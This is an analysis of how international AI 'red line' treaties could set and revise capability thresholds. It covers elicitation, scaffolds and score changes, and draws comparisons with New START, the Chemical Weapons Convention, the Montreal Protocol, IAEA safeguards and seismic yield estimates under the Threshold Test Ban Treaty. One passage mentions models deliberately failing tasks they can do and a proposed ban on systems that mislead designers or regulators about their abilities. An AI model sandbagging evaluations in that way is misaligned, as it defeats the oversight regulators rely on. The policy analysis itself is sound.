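This quantity does not depend on which protocol the technical body adopts, so a limit on it is method-independent. But Π(t) grows as people write new scaffolds, so c(m, t) can rise while m stays the same.

The invented model scores 30 under the original protocol and 60 under the revised one, against a threshold of 50. If the best testers in the world could have got 45 out of it on release day, then 15 of the 30 extra points come from better measurement and 15 from tools that did not yet exist. Even a perfect test that day would have put the model below the threshold. It crossed the line later, when somebody wrote the new scaffold, whereas the method-independent reading implies that it crossed on release day and the method-defined reading implies that it crossed when the new protocol took effect.

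Some of the gains researchers have measured plainly come from better measurement. The gains from AISI's larger token budgets on hacking tasks are an example, because anyone with enough money could have paid for the extra tokens from the start.

Scaffolds are harder to classify. A state that wants strict limits can argue that a scaffold is only text and code, which somebody could have written on release day, and that the model's responses to it follow from weights that have not changed. On this view, Π(t) contains every possible prompt and program, and almost nothing counts as new technology. But a scaffold can include another AI model. A scaffold that passed every task to a newer, stronger model would score highly whatever m was, which would not show that m had the ability. A protocol therefore needs a rule on how much of the work the surrounding software may do. No experiment can supply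 that rule, because it is part of deciding what to limit.

Responsibility also becomes unclear. If a programmer in one country publishes a scaffold that pushes another country's model past the red line, a ban on abilities puts the model developer's government in breach, even though that government did nothing and may have had no way to foresee the scaffold.

The comparison with steroids works best when a model has deliberately failed tasks it could do, because a protocol that gets around this uncovers an ability the model already had at release. The IDAIS scientists proposed a red line on this kind of deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

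For the IDAIS red line on weapons, testers could measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who do not. As search engines and other models improve, the people without the model do better, so the same model adds less. Under a protocol with an up-to-date comparison group, a model that had previously failed could pass, although it had lost no ability.

### What the treaty's words support

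Drafters can settle some of this in the sentence that states the red line. These three wordings are illustrations:

| Wording | Reading it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No system may score 50 or more on the test in Annex A | Method-defined | Whether this means the test as signed or as later revised |
| No system may be capable of carrying out serious cyberattacks | Method-independent | With whose tools, at what cost and at what date |
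| No system may be capable, with state-of-the-art elicitation, of carrying out serious cyberattacks | Method-independent, but with a limit that can move as techniques improve | Whether the state of the art is that of release day or of test day |

A named score gives governments the most certainty. If the wording refers to the test as signed, a revision does not change the limit until the states agree to it. If it refers to whatever version of the test is in force, the states have accepted future versions in advance, and only the procedure for revising the annex protects them.

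Experts value thresholds that outsiders can check, which is one advantage of a named score. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support averaged 1.56 for thresholds that outsiders can verify, but only 0.62 for thresholds in the form of numbers or ranges. The experts also agreed, at 1.47, that thresholds should be "future-proof". The survey acknowledges that this term can mean either robust to technological change or frequently updated, and uses it in the second sense. A treaty that used the word without defining it would leave its parties to dispute which meaning applies.

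The phrase "capable of" supports a ban on the ability itself, as does the IDAIS scientists' "able to". A government defending its developer could argue that a system is capable only of what it can do as released, with the tools its maker supplies. Another government could answer that the ban covers what the system can do in anyone's hands. The ordinary meaning of "capable" fits both readings, so a tribunal would have to turn to the rules of treaty interpretation.

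Adding "with state-of-the-art elicitation" rules out the narrower argument because it requires testers to use the best methods anyone has. An outdated protocol then no longer matches the treaty, so the technical body has to keep revising it. If "state-of-the-art" refers to the day of the test, a scaffold developed next year can put this year's model in breach, and states have agreed to that risk. If it refers to the day of release, only methods that existed then count. The drafters could specify which they mean with a few extra words, such as "available when the system was released". They would also need to say whether elicitation includes extra training.

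Bans on behaviour support the method-independent reading even more strongly. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that systems should refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even when a user tries to trick them. Developers would have to show that this holds for essentially all inputs, so a newly discovered trick would reveal a fault that the system already had. Compliance would also be very hard to prove, and the article concedes that developers of current language models probably could not prove it.

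The same article separates banned behaviours from banned uses, such as mass surveillance in public spaces. A ban on a use applies to what people do with a system, regardless of the system's capabilities, so revising a capability test cannot put anyone in breach of it.

Definitions can also leave less room for argument. The article recommends defining one zone that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This would help with the word "capable", since negotiators could agree in advance that, for example, extra tokens count towards a system's ability but help from a stronger model does not.

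### One threshold, five models

Suppose an agreement sets a threshold of 50, and the technical body replaces its protocol with one that draws out more of what models can do. Five models get these invented scores:

| Model | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 81 |
| B | 48 | 66 |
| C | 41 | 58 |
| D | 30 | 39 |
| E | 18 | 22 |

Under the old protocol only A is in breach. Under the new one, with the threshold still at 50, A, B and C are. The technical body can say truthfully that it has left the threshold alone, and the governments of B and C can say truthfully that the agreement now bars models it used to allow. A revision could hold any of three things constant:

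| What stays the same | Threshold on the new protocol | Models in breach |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 50 | A, B and C |
| The set of barred models | Above 66 and up to 81 | A |
| The level of danger | 60, if a study finds that this marks the same danger | A and B |

Keeping the number is the default because it requires no decision. It is also the right choice if the score's meaning doesn't depend on the protocol. For example, if a treaty bars any model that can carry out half of a fixed list of attacks, then half of the list is the same limit under every protocol, and the old test missed two breaches.

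Keeping the same models barred comes closest to what the states agreed to, and a government that reads the limit as method-defined will prefer it. But any threshold above 66 and up to 81 would do this, and the choice affects later models. If model F scores 70, a threshold of 68 bars it and a threshold of 75 allows it. Sometimes no threshold can keep the set the same. In Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the simplest scaffold but lost to it with the one that plans first. Under the simplest scaffold, a limit of 70% would bar only GPT-5.5. Under the planning scaffold, any limit that barred GPT-5.5 would also bar Gemini.

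A government that reads the red line as a ban on an ability should want to keep the level of danger constant, but that takes evidence from outside the test. The negotiators presumably chose 50 for a reason. Suppose it was a study that found unskilled people could break into a small company's network with the help of a model at that level. The technical body would have to repeat the study with the tools attackers have now and find the new score at which models give the same help, which is 60 in the table. If the new scaffold is already in public use, models B and C are more dangerous than when the states signed, and B is now dangerous enough to bar. If only the technical body has the scaffold, the danger from B and C has not grown, even though their scores have.

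Safeguards would not change the result. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a threshold that bars a model from having an ability, regardless of mitigations, though they note that no definition is universally accepted. Under their definition, B's government could not keep the model in use by promising that the model would refuse dangerous requests.

The surveyed experts support tying capability thresholds to danger, but not strongly. Agreement averaged 1.05 for basing thresholds on threat models, which describe how harm might come about, and 0.61 for basing them on studies of how much a system improves people's performance, the kind of evidence used for the threshold of 60. Agreement with deriving them from a level of unacceptable risk averaged 0.54 overall, with participants from companies close to neutral at −0.08 and everyone else at 0.70. The experts agreed more strongly, at 1.21,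 that the weaknesses of current tests make it hard to set capability thresholds at all.

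## How do treaties separate technical changes from amendments?

Negotiators in other fields also have to decide who may change a test or a limit, because detectors, lists of chemicals and scientific estimates go out of date. They usually provide a slow route for amendments, which states must ratify, and a faster one for smaller changes. Four treaty systems divide changes between these routes in different ways. General treaty law applies where a treaty has no rule of its own.

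### General treaty law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, sets the default rules for amending treaties. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party to a multilateral treaty has a right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to help negotiate it, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. If a state does not accept an amendment, the old text still governs its relations with the other parties.

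Both articles apply only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. States can therefore ratify a treaty that lets a committee change an annex or lets a majority bind a minority. Without such a clause, each new threshold in an AI agreement would bind only the states that accepted it. If thirty states accepted a lower threshold and one refused, developers in that state could lawfully keep a model that the others had banned, and people elsewhere could access it over the internet.

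States can also settle what a treaty means without amending it. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning or application, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Neither needs ratification, so a government that wants to avoid a parliamentary vote has a reason to call a change an interpretation.

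In 2018, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a set of conclusions on how far parties can use later agreements and practice to interpret a treaty. They form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The Commission presumes that parties who reach a later agreement "intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend or to modify it". It adds that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice alone "has not been generally recognized".

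This presumption does not prevent a red line from changing, because a later agreement can widen the range of possible meanings as well as narrow it. Suppose every party to a ban on systems "capable of serious cyberattacks" agreed that a system's ability includes whatever it can do with 50 million tokens. Their agreement would probably count as an interpretation, even if it put existing models in breach, because the word "capable" allows that reading. An agreement to read a threshold of 50 as 25 could not count as one, because the number has only one meaning.

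It also matters who agrees. A decision by a conference of the parties counts as a later agreement only to the extent that it expresses the parties' agreement in substance, whether or not they adopted it by consensus. A statement by a treaty's expert body may prompt the parties to agree, but a state's silence must not be presumed to mean that it accepts the experts' reading. A technical body therefore could not settle the meaning of "capable" by publishing a tougher protocol and treating states' silence as acceptance, unless the treaty gave it that power.

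This rule covers experts who serve in a personal capacity outside any international organisation. The Technical Secretariat in the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would belong to an international agency. Under the Commission's conclusions, an organisation's practice may contribute to interpreting its founding treaty, so a state in that system would be wise to object early to interpretations it opposes.

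A word's meaning can also change without any later agreement. In *Navigational and Related Rights (Judgment)* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The treaty made the San Juan river Nicaraguan but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". The judges first held that this meant "for the purposes of commerce", not "with articles of trade". Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "commerce" covered only trade in goods, so the right could not extend to boats carrying tourists.

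The Court presumed that, as a general rule, treaty parties intend a generic term's meaning to evolve. This applies if they knew the meaning was likely to change and the treaty is meant to last for a very long time or indefinitely. "Commerce" refers to a whole class of activity and the 1858 treaty has no end date, so the word's present meaning applies and includes carrying tourists for payment. The Court rejected Costa Rica's broader reading, which would have covered almost any boat on the river. It also cited cases in which it had kept a term's original meaning, such as "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 agreement between Britain and Germany.

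Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) reported a critique of this reasoning by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who thought the Court was confused about what interpretation involves. Judge Gilbert Guillaume agreed with the result for different reasons. A simpler explanation of the outcome is that "commerce" may mean the same today as in 1858, while people have found new kinds of business to do on the river.

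Both explanations could apply to a ban on systems capable of serious cyberattacks. The word "capable" might widen in meaning as experts come to judge systems by what they can do with good tools. Or it might keep its meaning while better scaffolds make more systems capable. Either way, an agreement of unlimited duration could bar more models without an amendment or a decision by the technical body. A score of 50 on a named test isn't a generic term, and an agreement that ends after ten years fits the condition on duration less well. Because the presumption that meanings evolve rests on what the parties intended, drafters can also exclude it by writing that terms keep the meaning they had at signature.

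### New START

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, signed in 2010 and known as New START, limited both countries' strategic nuclear arms until it expired in February 2026. Each could have no more than 1,550 warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers. A short main text set the limits, and a much longer Protocol contained definitions, inspection procedures and lists of equipment. Both parts needed ratification and had the same legal force, but the two governments could change them in different ways.

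Amendments entered into force as the treaty itself had, through ratification by both states. Article XV(2) added a faster route for changes to the Protocol that "do not affect substantive rights or obligations". The two governments could agree on these through a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, without ratification. Any change to the main text still required an amendment.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission used this power modestly. Its published agreements, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012), include three that cite Article XV(2). One, from 2015, set a deadline of 120 days into each year for the parties' annual discussion of missile test data. Another changed the dates for two exchanges of information in 2018, which is also a procedural change.

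The remaining agreement, from April 2017, is closer to a change in a testing protocol. A missile's front section can carry decoys and ballast as well as warheads. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, explains that these non-nuclear objects did not count towards the 1,550 limit and that inspectors could check them with radiation detectors. The 2017 agreement revised the list of American detectors. It specified two neutron detectors with counting times between 5 and 150 seconds, and required inspectors to take home any device that could measure other kinds of radiation. Changing the detectors could make inspectors' counts more or less accurate without changing how many warheads a missile carried. Both governments treated the revision as leaving their rights and obligations unchanged.

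The Commission had a separate power to agree measures that would improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", and in 2014 it used this power to introduce a test with a pass mark. The United States kept a cover on the front section of its Trident II submarine missiles while Russian inspectors viewed them. Under the 2014 agreement, the Americans would measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor twice, in front of the inspectors. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. A larger difference would have suggested the cover was not in the position used at an earlier demonstration, but it would not have put the United States over the warhead limit. The Commission could therefore set the pass mark without changing what the treaty allowed.

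An earlier commission did similar work under the first START treaty of 1991. That treaty had five parties after the Soviet Union broke up, and the US Department of State's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* set out how to obtain consent from all of them. Once at least two parties, including the United States, had signed an agreement, the others had 30 days to accept it or object. Silence counted as consent unless a signatory had ruled this out for that agreement and explained why. Any signatory could therefore require express consent to an important change.

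The same commission's second agreement corrected the declared data, including the number of non-deployed Soviet missiles for mobile launchers, from 60 to 66. It also replaced one Russian word in the inspection rules. More significantly, it stated that inspectors could not inspect silo training launchers, regardless of the other inspection rules.

The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, lists further changes under START, including extra procedures for confirming the dimensions of submarine missiles, notices about rescheduled activities, and a provision for diplomats to accompany inspectors. According to the fact sheet, none of them affected substantive rights or obligations. The Obama administration published it while seeking the Senate's approval of New START, and so had reason to present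 the commissions' powers as narrow. Most of the published agreements support that description, though a rule on what inspectors may not look at comes close to a change in rights.

The New START negotiators put the most consequential measuring rules in the treaty's main text, where the Commission could not change them. Article III specifies how to count warheads. The 1991 treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, even if a missile carried fewer. New START instead counts the warheads actually on each missile, but it counts every deployed bomber as one warhead. The analysis for the Senate explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting what they actually carried would have given zero.

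These counting rules could determine whether a country complied. Suppose a country had 1,500 warheads on missiles and 60 deployed bombers with no weapons loaded. Under Article III its total was 1,560, ten over the limit. If the rule had counted only loaded weapons, the total would have been 1,500 and the same forces would have been within the limit. Because the rule was in the treaty's main text, only a ratified amendment could change it.

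However, putting a rule in the main text protects it only partly, because the Protocol contained the definitions. For example, a bomber in a repair facility counted as "non-deployed" and was excluded from the total. A broader definition of "non-deployed" would have allowed more bombers to be excluded. The second condition in Article XV(2) covers this gap, since such a change would have affected an obligation regardless of where the definition appeared.

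Both governments had to agree to a change by either route, so neither could be outvoted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commissions' decisions as consensual. The practical difference was in domestic approval. In the United States, an amendment needed the Senate's consent, but a Protocol change did not. In an AI agreement that let a majority revise the annex, the wording that separates technical changes from amendments would also determine whether a state could have a new rule imposed on it.

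The words would also be harder to apply to AI tests. People can agree on whether a warhead is on a missile, whatever detector they use. Whether a tougher AI test affects a substantive obligation depends on whether the red line is method-independent or method-defined, and the governments would be arguing about that very question. Washington and Moscow had a similar dispute over missile defences, arguing for years about which tests turned a permitted system into a banned one.

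### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Three schedules in its Annex on Chemicals list the substances that states must declare and open to inspection. *Article XV Amendments* sets out the rules for changing the treaty and its annexes.

An amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the parties support considering the proposal. It passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against. It then takes effect for all parties once every state that voted in favour has ratified it. A state that abstains or stays away can therefore be bound by a new obligation its parliament never approved, although any state can block an amendment by attending and voting no.

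The simplified procedure applies to annex changes "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". It works as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate all possible consequences for the Convention | Director-General | 60 days from receiving the proposal |
| Recommend approval or rejection, and consider whether the change qualifies as administrative or technical | Executive Council of 41 states | 90 days from receiving the proposal |
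| Object to the recommendation | Any state | 90 days from receiving it |
| Decide the matter if a state has objected | Conference of all parties | At its next session |
| Bring the change into force for every state | Automatic | Normally 180 days after notice of approval |

Under the simplified procedure, a change that nobody opposes can take effect within about a year. If anyone objects, the Conference decides whether to adopt the change and whether it qualified for this procedure. The Conference tries for consensus but can adopt a change by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A single objection can therefore force a debate and delay the change but cannot block it, whereas a single vote against an amendment blocks the amendment.

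Negotiators excluded some provisions from the simplified procedure by name, however technical a proposed change might look. These are the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections, in which inspectors go to a suspected site at another state's request, the general principles for handling confidential information, and the rules that protect sensitive installations during inspections. All of them limit how far foreign inspectors can intrude on a state. Article XV sends "all changes to the Annex on Chemicals", which contains the schedules, through the simplified procedure. Nobody has to work out the effect of a proposed change to know which procedure applies to these parts of the treaty.

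States first used the procedure to change the schedules after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The organisation's staff identified the chemical and confirmed that no schedule listed it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The decisions appear in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

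The three governments submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018. The Council recommended it on 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day period, and one state then objected. Russia had also proposed additions, and an objection held up the Council's response to those too. The four governments negotiated, and Russia submitted a modified proposal in September 2019. On 27 November the Conference found that both proposals met the conditions of Article XV and adopted them. The changes entered into force in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

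China Daily quoted the organisation's press release, which called both decisions "technical changes". The description is accurate, because the additions made no new weapon illegal. In the official text in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), states undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons, and this ban does not depend on the schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, on the website of India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), explains that the definition of a chemical weapon covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities suit those purposes.

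A toxic chemical made to poison people is a chemical weapon whether or not a schedule names it, so the Salisbury agent was already illegal in March 2018. After it was added to Schedule 1, states also had to declare the facilities that make it, accept inspections there and keep within small permitted quantities. This placed new duties on any laboratory already studying one of the newly listed chemicals for protective purposes. States accepted these duties through a fast procedure because the basic ban did not change.

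An AI agreement could use this arrangement only if its red line did not depend on the annex. If the treaty banned any system intended to cause a certain harm or capable of causing it, and a test score only triggered inspections, experts could revise the test the same way the chemical schedules were revised.

### The Montreal Protocol

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* goes much further, because its fast route can change the limits themselves. It restricts how much of each group of ozone-depleting substances a country may produce and consume. Since some substances do more damage than others, the limits apply to a weighted total. If a country consumes q₁ tonnes of one substance and q₂ of another, and w₁ and w₂ are their ozone-depleting potentials, its calculated level is

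L = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂.

Scientists estimate the ozone-depleting potentials listed in the Montreal Protocol's annexes. Article 2(9) lets the parties adopt "adjustments" to these potentials and to the amount and timing of the cuts. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must first try for consensus, but as a last resort may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority. An adopted adjustment is "binding on all Parties" without ratification, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after notification, according to the rule quoted in the University of Oregon's copy of *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

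The parties have repeatedly used this procedure to tighten limits. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), transitional substitutes for the more damaging CFCs. The limit is a country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the parties changed that percentage in the Protocol's text from 3.1 to 2.8. For a country with 1989 calculated levels of 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 5,000 tonnes of HCFCs, the limit fell from 8,100 tonnes to 7,800.

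The potentials resemble a testing protocol more closely, because they determine how much a given quantity counts. Suppose a country consumes 1,000 tonnes of a substance with a potential of 0.5, under a ceiling of 550. Its calculated level is 500 and it complies. If the parties then raise the potential to 0.6, its calculated level becomes 600 and it is in breach, although neither its consumption nor the ceiling has changed. Revising a potential follows the same procedure as cutting the ceiling directly, so calling the change scientific does not make a stricter limit easier to adopt.

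Tying a ceiling to past consumption can reduce the effect of a revised potential. If the ceiling of 550 came from 1,100 tonnes of the same substance in a reference year, recalculating that year with the new potential would raise the ceiling to 660, and the country would still comply. The adjustment is less exact when a limit covers several substances and a country has moved from one to another since the reference year, because the revision then changes the reference-year and current totals by different proportions.

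The power to bind dissenting parties comes with safeguards. Governments decide on adjustments, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments by experts. At first, the required two-thirds majority also had to include countries representing at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. Large consumers lost the protection their share of consumption had given them, while developing countries could now block an adjustment as a group, however little they consumed.

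The advance consent is also limited to adjustments for substances that the Protocol already controls. Governments have added new groups of substances through amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. The parties used both routes in London in June 1990. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments agreed on 29 June entered into force on 7 March 1991. The London Amendment, which added more substances, entered into force in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the parties again adopted both adjustments and an amendment in Copenhagen in 1992.

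Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol knew which substances could face tighter limits and how the vote would work, though not how strict the limits would become. An AI agreement could likewise name a red line and let a large majority change its threshold and test together. The comparison is weaker on predictability. When the limit on an ozone-depleting substance falls, a country can cut production by a known amount over several years. A developer whose model exceeds a new capability threshold may be unable to reduce that capability slightly, and may have to withdraw the whole model.

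### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to classify changes to its inspection methods. The agency checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors report to a Board of Governors of 35 states, which can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council.

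After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites the Agency was already visiting. Routine inspections had focused on the material and facilities that states declared, so they had little chance of finding undeclared work. In 1993 the Agency began a review of its methods, called Programme 93+2 because it aimed to produce proposals within two years.

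Staff sorted the proposed measures into those the Agency could use under its existing agreements with states (Part 1) and those that needed new legal authority (Part 2). In 1995 the Board accepted that Part 1 could go ahead. In 1997 it approved a model text for Part 2, the Model Additional Protocol, which each state could then conclude with the Agency.

Environmental sampling, for example, was split between the two parts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories then look for minute particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work that counting declared material would miss. Sampling at places inspectors could already enter was a Part 1 measure. Sampling elsewhere required access that states had not granted, so it went into Part 2. Part 2 also covered information on activities that involved no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts.

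Both cases used the same method, with the same power to expose a violation, but they differed in the access the state had to provide. The Agency could justify using a much better detection technique without new consent because its existing agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. A state caught by sampling had broken its obligation before the inspectors arrived. The limit was method-independent, and sampling only improved its enforcement.

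Because the inspectors' new powers required each state's separate consent, states could decline them, and some did. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 and applied it for a time, but never ratified it. Inspectors therefore had wider access in some countries than in others, even though the ban on diverting material applied to all of them.

Under this approach, a technical body could use better prompts, more tokens or a new scaffold on any AI model it could already test. The body would need a new agreement before it could require a company to hand over a model's weights or let testers train the model further. The approach would not settle whether a higher score on the improved test proved an earlier breach, since new tools can add to a model's ability.

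### One revision under the four designs

Suppose a new protocol adds a scaffold and allows ten attempts instead of one, which puts the invented model from earlier over the threshold. If an AI agreement copied one of the four designs, its rules would treat the new protocol as follows:

| Design | What decides the route | Route for the new protocol | Could the developer's government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
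| New START | Whether substantive rights or obligations change | Disputed | Yes, on either route |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Whether the change is only administrative or technical | Probably the simplified procedure | Only with the support of more than a third of the states voting |
| Montreal Protocol | Whether the agreement already allows adjustments to the item | Adjustment | Only with enough allies to deny one of the required majorities |
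| IAEA | Whether inspectors already have the authority | Immediate use, if testers already have access to the model | No, unless the test needs new access |

The first two rows use similar language but can lead to opposite results. Allowing ten attempts instead of one is technical by nature, and a government could honestly say so even if the change put its rival's best model in breach. Whether the change affects an obligation depends on its consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters could rely on the nature of a change because they had placed the ban elsewhere and named the provisions they wanted to exclude from the simplified procedure. If negotiators copied the phrase "administrative or technical" into an agreement on test scores without those two features, the red line could be revised by the simplified procedure.

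## When has a new test been treated as a new limit?

Even when a treaty or statute separates technical changes from substantive ones, somebody has to decide which kind a given revision is. Governments, cities and companies disputed that decision in four well-documented cases, two under arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow and two under air pollution laws.

### Soviet nuclear tests and the American formula

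The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the number came from last-minute bargaining. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they were observing it.

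The treaty limited the energy an explosion releases, which is a physical quantity, so the limit was method-independent. However, the United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites and had to estimate yields from seismic waves recorded far away. Seismologists work out a magnitude from the size of the P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth and usually arrive first, and average it over many stations. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The constants in the official American formula were classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

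log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude. The formula suits Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves far better, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Analysts therefore have to subtract a correction, b:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25(m − b) − 4.95

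Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in b has a large effect. In the years after 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached magnitudes of about 6.2. For a test of that size, the formula gives these yields:

| Correction b | Estimated yield | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 kilotons | Treats Kazakhstan as if it were Nevada |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons | US government's choice in 1977 |
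| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | One technique based on the shape of the seismic signal |
| 0.45 | 175 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's preferred value |

The same seismic record can therefore indicate an explosion more than four times the limit or one slightly above it. The US government had an early sign that the Nevada formula did not work everywhere in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh say that studies inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s. The government accepted this only in 1977, and then set the bias at 0.2 although the evidence pointed to at least 0.4.

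Two independent methods supported the higher value of b. Surface waves, which travel along the ground, are hardly affected by the deep rock, and they gave much lower yields for the Soviet tests than uncorrected P waves did. The surface-wave and P-wave estimates agreed when b was about 0.45 for the Kazakh site. P-wave arrival times also gave a value of about 0.45.

Critics of the Soviet Union thought even the small correction of 1977 was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it brought tests once estimated at 300 kilotons into compliance. In the published formula, a correction of 0.2 divides every estimate by about 1.8, which turns 300 kilotons into roughly 170. A newspaper column, *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, dated the change to 1978 and called it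 a secret decision that in effect doubled the size of permitted tests. Its unnamed sources said the Soviets then doubled their explosions, which made intelligence officials suspect a leak.

The seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests rose after 1976, from about 5.8 to 6.2. With a correction of 0.45, that is a rise in yield from about 55 kilotons to 175, which looks like a testing programme working its way up to the limit. The seismic record alone could not show whether the Soviet Union had learned how its rival measured yields or was simply using its full allowance.

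While the correction was still low, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The CIA revised its method in 1986 and lowered its yield estimates for large Soviet tests, but the administration kept the charge. In February 1987, in *National Security Decision Directive 260* on Soviet noncompliance, published by the State Department, Reagan acknowledged that the government was still reviewing its methods for estimating yields and said the finding would stand until the studies were complete.

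Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the committee of agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary's office and the arms control agency thought they had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA doubted it. Hafemeister says the disagreement came down to the value of b, and that Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. He thinks the process was politicised to ease the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine also blame politics. But Hafemeister was on the losing side, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had funded seismic monitoring in the Soviet Union.

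Congress's Office of Technology Assessment provided a more neutral check. Its *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit. Neither result proved cheating, because random error would put about half of the estimates slightly above the limit even if a country always tested at exactly 150 kilotons. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield precisely.

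To reduce the uncertainty, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other data, including yields, on two explosions in each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Some experts also thought the data would be of little use unless somebody could verify it.

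Reagan wanted direct measurement instead. In the American method, called CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Gordon (1986), in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute*, reported that Reagan would not let the treaty take effect until Moscow accepted new verification measures. CIA experts called the administration's plan deficient, and Energy Department officials feared that Soviet visitors would learn secrets about American weapons.

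In 1988 American experts measured a Soviet test on site in Kazakhstan. The first Bush administration dropped the charge of Soviet noncompliance in 1990, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, with extensive new verification procedures. The limit was 150 kilotons throughout. The American assessment of Soviet compliance changed because officials changed a number in their own formula and then checked it at the site.

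Washington did not need Moscow's consent for any of this because the treaty did not prescribe an official formula. Under an AI agreement, a national testing institute could likewise run its own protocol on a foreign model and accuse the developer's government of a breach, even if the model had passed the test in the annex. To prevent that, the agreement would have to give legal effect only to results from the annexed protocol. It could also require any accusing government to run the same test on its own companies' models, as the American analysts did with their own explosions.

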